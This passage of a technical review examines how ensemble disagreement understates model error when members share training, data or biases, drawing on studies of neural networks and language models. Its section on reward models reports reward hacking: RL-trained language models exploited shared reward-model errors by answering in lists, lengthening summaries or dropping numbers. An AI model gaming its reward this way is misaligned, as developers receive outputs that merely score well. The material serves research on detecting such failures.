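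The hypothesis is that a single wide network resembles an ensemble. Each layer sums over many units, so if different sets of units compute different versions of the answer, the network's output averages them. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles.

Kirsch looked for such hidden members by training ten masks on a single MNIST network of 64 times the base width. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of the weight matrices and drops the others. The training rewarded masks for low loss on the training data and for differing from one another. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the intact network's prediction.

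Kirsch also tested existing large image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many of these average over regions of the image just before the final prediction. Kirsch removed that step to get a separate prediction for each region, then treated these predictions as ensemble members. In the ResNet models, disagreement between regions was mostly better than the intact model's entropy for deciding which predictions to reject, but calibration got worse. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

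The evidence from extraction is weak. Kirsch trained the masks to differ, so extraction might produce varied sub-networks from a large network even if the intact network does not average them. The sub-networks also matched the low disagreement of wide networks and did not recover the higher disagreement of narrow ones. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible and that extraction does not prove the mechanism.

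The effect is also too small to fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a wide network averages many independent parts. Averaging 128 independent parts would divide the variance by 128, but making the networks 128 times wider divided the mutual information on digits by only about four. If wide networks do average internally, their parts must be strongly correlated.

Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, though Kirsch's claim that all seeds lead to the same function in that theory is not true in general. In the formula that He and colleagues derived, each member keeps part of its random initial function however wide the network is.

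### Spread and error in language models

A fall in disagreement is misleading only if the error does not fall with it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both disagreement and error in language models. They split the reducible loss into a visible part, which combining the members removes, and an invisible part, which remains. They tested on web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

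Three of the model families are public and include several seeds at each size. Pythia has 6 to 10 usable seeds, while DataDecide and Delphi have three each. DataDecide comes in two versions, one trained on the text collection C4 and the other on Dolma. The fourth family pairs Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size, so the models in each pair differ in more than their seeds. The fifth is a set of small models, trained for the study, that predict text one byte at a time.

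In every family, both parts of the loss roughly followed a power law, N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. A part with a larger exponent γ falls faster as N grows.

| Family | Parameters in the fit | Exponent for spread | Exponent for invisible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
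| Qwen pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |

When the number of parameters increases tenfold, the spread falls to 63% of its original value if the exponent is 0.20, and to 83% if it is 0.08. The invisible loss falls to between 47% and 68% of its original value. The exact exponents depend on which models are included in the fit. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues included Pythia's two smallest sizes, the exponent for Pythia's spread was 0.14 instead of 0.20.

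An ensemble's spread can shrink while its share of the reducible loss grows, because the rest of the reducible loss falls faster. From the smallest Delphi model to the largest, the spread fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte of text, and the average member's loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446. If 0.334 of the loss is irreducible at both sizes, the reducible loss fell from 0.331 to 0.113. The spread roughly halved, but rose from 9.3% to 14.4% of the reducible loss. In the same units and under the same assumption, this share in the other seed ensembles ranged from 5% for the smallest DataDecide models to 15% for a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters.

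Ensembles of large models report less uncertainty than ensembles of small models and still miss most of the error, but on this evidence they do not miss a larger share of it. The reducible loss of an average member was about 11 times the spread for the smallest Delphi models and 7 times for the largest. These ratios are averages over a lot of text, so multiplying the spread on one input by 7 would not give the error on that input.

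These shares depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for real text. It cannot be higher than the lowest loss any model has achieved, which on this text was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's 0.334. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated the loss curves to get a best estimate of 0.317, and they considered values down to 0.260. The table applies different assumptions to their measurements of the Delphi models.

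| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.204 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

If the irreducible loss were below about 0.204, the visible share would shrink with model size instead of growing. For the other public families, the trend reverses at values between 0.144 and 0.201. All of these values are below the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered plausible, so the share probably grows with size, though perhaps slowly. Their range leaves out some sources of uncertainty, such as the choice of seeds and texts.

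Extrapolating the fits to a trillion parameters, nearly 70 times the size of the largest model in them, gives projected visible shares between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family. The projections widen to between 10% and 42% if the irreducible loss varies over the range considered. Most of the reducible loss therefore remains invisible in these projections, even at that size.

The spread also became a better guide to where the error is. For the largest models in each of the four public families, the spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in reducible loss between individual predictions, while the entropy of a single model explained 10% to 27%. For the byte-level models, entropy explained more than the spread at every size. The true probabilities are unknown, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions in their place. This comparison would miss any error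 the stronger model shares with the ensemble.

### Members that branch from one training run

The seed ensembles in those measurements consist of models trained separately from start to finish. A less expensive method is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and let each copy continue with the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their byte-level models, branching at four points in training and comparing each pair's spread with that of an independent pair. If b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total, the results approximately follow

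share of the spread lost = 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

Sharing the first eighth of training before branching loses about a third of the spread, sharing the first half loses about 63%, and sharing the first nine tenths loses about 82%, so the early part of training matters most. For a pair of models, sharing the first half saves a quarter of the computation, which is a poor tradeoff if the purpose is to measure uncertainty.

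Shared training reduces the spread between models without reducing their individual errors. In one comparison, two models that branched late in training had almost exactly the same average loss as two trained independently. The late pair's spread was a quarter as large, at 0.0075 bits per byte against 0.0303, and its combined prediction had a loss 0.023 bits per byte higher. The late pair had more of their error in common, so less of it showed up as disagreement.

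The latest branch that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured came after 62.5% of training, so the figure of 82% is an extrapolation. The formula must fail at the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% for two models that share all their training and are therefore identical. The study also had only one parent and one independent model at each size, and the largest had 170 million parameters.

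The same issue affects ensembles whose members all start from one pretrained model. In Jain and Bates's tests on news articles and skin lesions, for instance, the variation between seeds does not include differences that another pretraining run would have produced.

### Members that share most of their weights

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) further reduce the resources an ensemble needs. Fine-tuning normally changes every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and adapters of rank 8, LoRA learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters trained from different seeds on one frozen model. B starts at zero, so all members initially make the same predictions.

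Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the models that had completed 62.5% of training, and these pairs kept only 9% to 18% of an independent pair's spread. Copies that continued training all their weights from the same point kept 25% to 38%, so using adapters cut the spread by a further factor of two to four. Raising the adapters' rank made the individual models more accurate but did not reliably increase the spread. The adapters also used different optimiser settings from the full copies, which may account for part of the gap.

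Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles for classification. The two findings are compatible because Mühlematter and colleagues compared LoRA ensembles with other ensembles fine-tuned from one shared model. A LoRA ensemble can do well in that comparison and still miss most of the variation between separately pretrained models.

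BatchEnsemble also gives its members a shared weight matrix. Member i multiplies the entry in each row and column by two learned numbers, one for the row and one for the column:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Four members of a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns need only 8,000 numbers beyond the shared million, and all four can make their predictions in a single pass.

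Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared this method with deep ensembles of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for equally weighted members is the same as the mutual information. On heavily corrupted photographs they found:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
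| Single network | 55.8% | 2.55 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was wrong on almost half of the photographs, but its members hardly disagreed. On photographs of house numbers, its disagreement was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues compared the members directly in a small MNIST network and found that the members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class, even on unfamiliar images.

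Although the members share a matrix, their row and column factors could in principle differ enough to make the members less similar, but training did not produce such differences. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, but it did not report how much the members disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would produce more disagreement.

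### Reward models that share their mistakes

Shared training has practical consequences for reward models, which score a language model's outputs by how much people would probably like them. Developers use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Both uses favor high scores, so they will find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should make reward hacking harder, provided that the members overrate different answers.

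Gleave and Irving (2022) had poor results with ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained model, and suspected that this made the members too similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times on data about human preferences, so that they could compare ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

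All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but they differed on answers that one of them had scored highest among several. Models from the same pretraining run as that one tended to overrate those answers too, while models from other pretraining runs scored them much lower.

Ensembles improved the choice of summaries in a task of summarising Reddit posts. The summary chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, ensembles still did better, but this evaluation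 showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds had errors in common, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

- A model trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not, but about 50% of the trained model's answers were.
- A model trained to summarise posts doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more from the original.
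- A model trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers.

Similar changes appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues trained the language model on individual members of the ensemble. They also tried subtracting the members' standard deviation from the average score, so that the language model would avoid answers on which the members disagreed, but this made little difference overall. They argue that the reward models share errors because training pushes the language model towards outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

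Many reward ensembles share more than these did. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, partly trained one reward model on top of a 2-billion-parameter language model, froze the language model, and attached nine more output layers. The ten members differ in only 20,480 parameters. If the frozen language model represents a bad answer the same way as a good one, all ten members will score the two alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their output layers.

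Later theory is consistent with the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, a language model trained on an ensemble of n reward models approaches the best achievable result as n grows, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. Adding more members does not remove a bias they all share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model wrongly added one point to answers that contain a list, the scores would be the same as if lists really made answers one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

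Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the ensemble can overrate the answer it picks. If v is the variance of the ensemble's error and K is the number of candidates, the expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset in the scores. This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For five reward models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the bound when picking the best of 64 answers is 1.3 if the errors are independent and 2.4 if their correlation is 0.6. With the same correlation but only four candidates, it is 1.4. Choosing among more candidates therefore increases the overrating that shared error can cause.

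Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems, using the average judgment of four models as the reward: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with more training while the average reward kept rising. The average alone does not establish that the training fooled all four judges, because the Qwen model was also changing and could have begun to rate its own answers more highly.

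## How far agreement among models is evidence that they are right

Agreement among models is evidence for a prediction only if the models would agree less often when the prediction is wrong. Agreement among members with shared training is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among models that err independently. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)

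Agreement can mean that all members predict the same class, or that their mutual information is below some threshold, as long as the same standard applies to right and wrong predictions.

Suppose 80% of predictions of a certain kind are right, and the models agree on 90% of the right ones. The less often they agree on the wrong ones, the more strongly their agreement suggests that a prediction is right.

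| Chance of agreement when wrong | Ratio | Odds after agreement | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 360 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 36 to 1 | 97.3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 85.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If wrong models agree 1% of the time, about one agreed prediction in 360 is wrong. If they agree 60% of the time, one in seven is wrong, and at 90% their agreement is no evidence that they are right. An engineer needs cases with known answers to tell which of these rates applies, because an agreed prediction looks the same at every rate.

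Adding members to an ensemble helps detect only the errors they don't share. Suppose 10% of the first member's wrong predictions come from a flaw that affects every member, such as a gap in the training data. On the other 90%, each additional member repeats the first member's mistake with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. Two members then agree on 28% of the wrong predictions and five agree on 10.1%, but adding more members can't bring the figure below 10%. Even if the members always agree when they are right, their agreement can raise the odds that a prediction is right from 4 to 1 to at most 40 to 1.

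### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether agreement among models is evidence that they are right. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, traces the dispute to the population biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 defended robustness analysis, a method of checking whether different but related models give the same result. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He reasoned that every model simplifies, but in different ways, so a result common to all the models probably does not depend on any of their particular simplifications.

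In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober replied that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" and disputed its bearing on truth. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But we usually know that all of them are false in some respect, so a shared result may come from a shared falsehood. The argument depends on the "lies" being independent, and it is hard to say what independence between models means or how to check it.

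Climate scientists writing in the field's leading journals often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence, although modelling groups share assumptions and even code. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked whether agreement on an interesting prediction about future climate makes the prediction likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes a claim to have evidence for it more secure. None of the arguments Parker considered established any of these for the climate models of the time, because the models could agree through a shared error. Parker found better prospects for such arguments in some other fields.

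Defenders of robustness point out that, besides agreeing with one another, climate models reproduce many different kinds of data, and many of their parts have independent support from physics and observation. If models that treat clouds differently all predict warming from greenhouse gases, the prediction does not depend on one treatment of clouds, and the evidence for the models' shared physics also supports the prediction. Defenders therefore see the models' shared core as a strength, provided that it has been tested.

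Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that when inferring confirmation from agreement fails, the problem lies in the hypotheses being compared rather than in the models. Agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when those hypotheses exclude one another. For example, warming of more than two degrees and warming of more than three can both be true, so agreement on the first is not in itself evidence against the second. The classes in an ordinary classification task exclude one another, so an ensemble of classifiers meets Dethier's condition, but shared error can still make its members' agreement misleading.

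Agreement among models is evidence against errors that come from the ways they differ, but not against errors that come from what they share. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seeds, so their agreement mainly shows that the prediction does not depend on the seed. Those who defend agreement as evidence also argue that what the models share has independent support, but this would require separate evidence that the network design and training data suit the input in question.

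### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

On ordinary test data, disagreement predicts error far better than this reasoning suggests. Two networks that each misclassify 10% of a test set could disagree on anywhere from 0% of it, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if their errors never overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that the disagreement rate of two networks trained on separate datasets nearly equals their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that this almost holds even when the networks share their training data and differ only in random seed.

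They trained image networks of many widths, depths and batch sizes on three benchmarks. For one design trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the average results over 100 networks were:

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

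When the networks had the same training data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so the disagreement rate was a close but somewhat low estimate of the error. It also reflected small differences in accuracy between designs. An engineer could therefore estimate the test error from unlabelled examples by training a second network.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and take all photographs that a fraction q of networks would label "cat", counting over every possible seed. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of these photographs. If the vote shares are calibrated, a fraction q of the photographs really do show cats. A random network is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q, so its error rate is

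q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This equals the disagreement rate. At q = 0.9, for example, both are 18%. This is true of every such group of photographs, so it is true of the whole test set.

When q = 1, calibration requires every photograph in the group to show a cat, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble of this kind is never unanimously wrong. The theorem assumes calibration, and so it excludes the errors that disagreement cannot reveal.

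The disagreement rate can also match the error rate without perfect calibration, because different kinds of photograph can offset each other. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, every network gets the same 12 wrong and the same 888 right, and each network independently has an 80% chance of being right on each of the other 100. On average, a network makes 12 + 20 = 32 errors. Two networks disagree on an average of 32 photographs, all among the 100, so both rates are 3.2%. The disagreement rate therefore estimates the overall error rate exactly, even though the 12 shared errors produce no disagreement. Nakkiran and Bansal found a similar balance in real networks, where error exceeded disagreement on many inputs and fell below it on many others.

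The result also concerns a different kind of disagreement from the one an ensemble reports as epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that disagreement between predicted labels measures total uncertainty. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, they predict different labels, but their mutual information is only 0.0002 nats.

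Their main objection is that the argument is circular. The gap between disagreement and test error can be no larger than the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring that error requires labels for the same data. Anyone who has those labels can measure the test error directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration on one dataset carries over to another.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, both on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest on uncertain or unfamiliar inputs, where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset, so the relationship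 seems real, but calibration does not explain it well.

Jiang and colleagues made only limited claims about distribution shift. They trained networks on one of four styles of image, such as photographs or sketches, and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, the match between disagreement and test error held approximately, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. They acknowledged that they could not predict when an ensemble would be calibrated.

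### Agreement on shifted data

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to their results under distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods on classification problems as the test data moved away from the training data. Ensembles kept more of their accuracy and were less overconfident than the other methods. The usual explanation was that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence of their average.

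Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. As with entropy, the ensemble's total uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty plus a term for their disagreement, which here is the variance between their predictions.

If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The averaged prediction of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.32. The difference of 0.02 is the variance between the two members' predictions, summed over the two classes.

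Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The variance was higher on average on shifted photographs, as the usual explanation predicts. But when they compared familiar and shifted photographs on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the variance differed by a few percentage points at most, or by too little to be statistically significant. The members disagreed more under shift because the individual networks were more often uncertain.

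If the members are each confident about a shifted photograph, they should agree on it about as much as they would on a familiar one. But Kirsch and Gal's results suggest that a given level of confidence is less reliable under shift. If so, agreement is weaker evidence that the members are right about the shifted photograph, and the amount of disagreement doesn't show that it is weaker.

These findings are consistent with the earlier benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared ensembles with other methods. Abe and colleagues confirm that an ensemble does better than one of its members, but they dispute the reason, because a single larger network gave similar benefits in their tests. They also found that performance on shifted data was related to performance on familiar data in the same way for ensembles as for single networks.

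That finding may not extend to every kind of model. In the largest public language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, the spread was a better guide to reducible loss than one model's entropy. This suggests that disagreement can carry information that a single model's confidence lacks. But those tests did not control for the members' own uncertainty in the same way, so the two results are hard to compare.

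### The same uncertainty with different accuracy

The link between uncertainty and accuracy also depends on the network design. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained ensembles of three designs on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean photographs and on ones with 9% of the pixels turned white.

| Network design | Photographs | Accuracy | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
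|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Clean | 45% | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Convolutional | Clean | 75% | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Attention-based | Clean | 65% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected | Noisy | 41% | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional | Noisy | 20% | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| Attention-based | Noisy | 20% | 1.12 | 0.27 |

Within each design, both measures of uncertainty correctly rose when noise lowered accuracy, but comparisons between designs were misleading. On clean photographs, the fully connected ensemble was the least accurate and had the lowest mutual information. Nearly all its uncertainty was classed as aleatoric, even though the convolutional networks got 75% of the same photographs right. Total uncertainty was also an unreliable guide to accuracy, at 1.07 for an ensemble with 75% accuracy and 1.12 for another with 20%.

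On noisy handwritten digits, the designs with lower mutual information were more accurate. Linander and colleagues attribute this to the digits being simple enough for all three designs to learn the important features. A mutual information threshold that works for one design or dataset therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

Even within one design, neither measure was enough to predict accuracy. For the attention-based networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as mutual information fell, but at a given level of mutual information it did not depend on total uncertainty. For the fully connected networks, accuracy followed total uncertainty much more closely. Linander and colleagues therefore built a lookup table. They divided the possible pairs of values into a 16 × 16 grid and used 10,000 labelled photographs to record the accuracy in each cell. This amounts to measuring how often predictions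 are right at a given level of agreement, which was assumed in the calculation with odds.

They used the table for active learning, choosing the 50 photographs with the lowest expected accuracy in each of 20 rounds. This improved the networks faster than choosing by mutual information or by total uncertainty. They concede that the comparison favored the table, because the other two methods did not use the 10,000 labels. The table describes only the data that went into it, so it could be wrong for new kinds of input.

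### Overall error and individual errors

An ensemble can estimate a model's average performance well but its performance on a particular case poorly. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 networks to examine this in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*. Neural operators take a whole function as input and predict another function. Engineers use them as fast replacements for simulations, for example to predict how a material responds to a pattern of forces.

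In one of the two test problems, the networks learned a mathematical transformation of polynomials. Yen and colleagues drew 50 training sets of 250 functions each and trained 15 networks on every set, using the same 15 sets of initial weights each time. They then checked whether the 15 networks from one training set could accurately estimate the 80% quantile of the errors across all 50 sets, which is the error that 80% of networks stay below.

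For error averaged over all test functions, most ensembles came within 10% of the right distribution, provided that each training function had at least 75 sample points. Estimates for individual test functions were less accurate. With 125 sample points, estimates from two designs based on DeepONet, an early neural operator, were off by more than 10% for about 65% of test functions, compared with 45% for kernel neural operators and 11% for Fourier neural operators. Estimates were off by more than 30% for about 15% of functions with the DeepONet designs and at most 2% with the others.

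Yen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Models trained on different sets performed similarly on average but did better on different test functions. The initial weights often explained most of the variation in average error, so an ensemble that varied only those weights captured that variation well. But it could not show how its members' shared training set had affected their error on a single function.

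The second problem, a two-dimensional differential equation, gave better results. On coarse grids, usually fewer than one in ten estimates were off by more than 10%, though the proportion rose on finer grids for several designs. Some large relative mistakes also mattered little in practice, because the most accurate networks had tiny errors.

Yen and colleagues had an easier task than someone using an ensemble in practice, because they knew the solution. They used it to calculate each network's error, then asked whether those errors were typical of networks trained on other data. A user without the solution would have to infer the errors from disagreement alone, and could miss errors common to all 50 training sets.

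### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds, so their agreement should be better evidence. Multiple-choice tests allow a direct check, because two models that are both wrong may still choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public collections of results, one from Stanford's HELM project with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face with 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

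When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on errors more often, but models without these links still agreed far more often than random choice would predict. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

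More accurate models were more alike in their errors. In the fitted regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. For Hugging Face, the same change in accuracy raises the rate from 40% to 45%, with the models' other features held fixed.

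These figures describe only questions that both models got wrong. Accurate models fail on fewer questions, and those questions may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models may share fewer errors in total than two weak ones. But when a strong model is wrong, a second strong model is less likely to expose the error by choosing a different wrong answer.

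To convert such figures into odds, we also need to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second model right when the first is right | 80% | 90% |
| Second model wrong when the first is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
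| Same answer when the first is wrong | 6.7% | 36% |
| Odds that an agreed answer is right | 48 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The 60% chance that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong is an assumption for illustration. The 60% chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong is the HELM average. Agreement is still useful when errors are correlated, because it raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 91%. But about one in 11 agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in 49 if the errors were independent.

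Larger groups of models can also make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of the models. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 61%, or 23 of the 37 models. On some questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. These 160 questions are an unusual sample, a little over 1% of the total, and newer models may get many of them right.

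Correlated errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Forecasting provides another test, although it is easy to read too much into the main result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

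That correlation would be high even for forecasters with no shared bias, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If half the questions resolved to yes, two forecasters giving independent random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have an error correlation of 0.86. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

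### When a second model exposes a repeated error

Comparing different models can still reveal errors that repeated answers from one model hide. A common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time appears certain. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added a comparison with other models. Their epistemic measure is

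average similarity of the model's answers to one another − average similarity of its answers to those of other models

where similarity refers to meaning, not wording. The measure is high when a model is consistent but other models give different answers.

One study tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement between models, was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Comparing models therefore helped identify errors that a model repeated consistently.

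Adding the epistemic measure to the variation in a model's own answers improved the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one. Both methods used ten sampled answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC rose by 0.15. On a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores mean that many errors still went undetected.

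The method worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that on such tasks the models give similar answers when they are right and different answers when they are wrong, which makes agreement good evidence that they are right. Summarising was a problem for the method because a text has many good summaries. Models often differ even when all of them are right, so their disagreement is weak evidence of error.

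The gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Another possible reason is that the models had learned the same misconceptions and so agreed on wrong answers.

These results are compatible with the high rates of shared error in multiple-choice tests. In the example with correlated errors, the second model gives a different answer in 64% of the cases where the first is wrong, while a model that always repeats its answer would never reveal a mistake through disagreement. Open questions also allow more ways to be wrong than three or nine listed options, so identical errors should be less common. Some shared errors remain, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models have similar training data or architectural biases, their disagreement can understate the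 true epistemic uncertainty.

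## Methods for detecting error that the ensemble does not report

Comparing the ensemble's predictions with known labels reveals errors whether or not the members share them. The labels have to come from examples held out from training, because a network can fit its training labels closely and still be wrong about similar inputs.

### Checking predictions region by region

A model's overall test error can match its reported uncertainty even if the two differ widely in particular regions. For example, the straight line fitted to y = x² has a total uncertainty of 0.099 at every input, which equals its average squared error, so an overall comparison would show no discrepancy.

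Suppose an engineer looks only at 20 held-out examples with x between −0.1 and 0.1. Their average squared error is about 0.12, which is too close to 0.099 to be conclusive with so few examples. But the outcomes fall below the line by an average of 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.02. Averaging the signed errors mostly cancels the noise and leaves the bias. The square of that average is about 0.11, so most of the squared error in this region is reducible.

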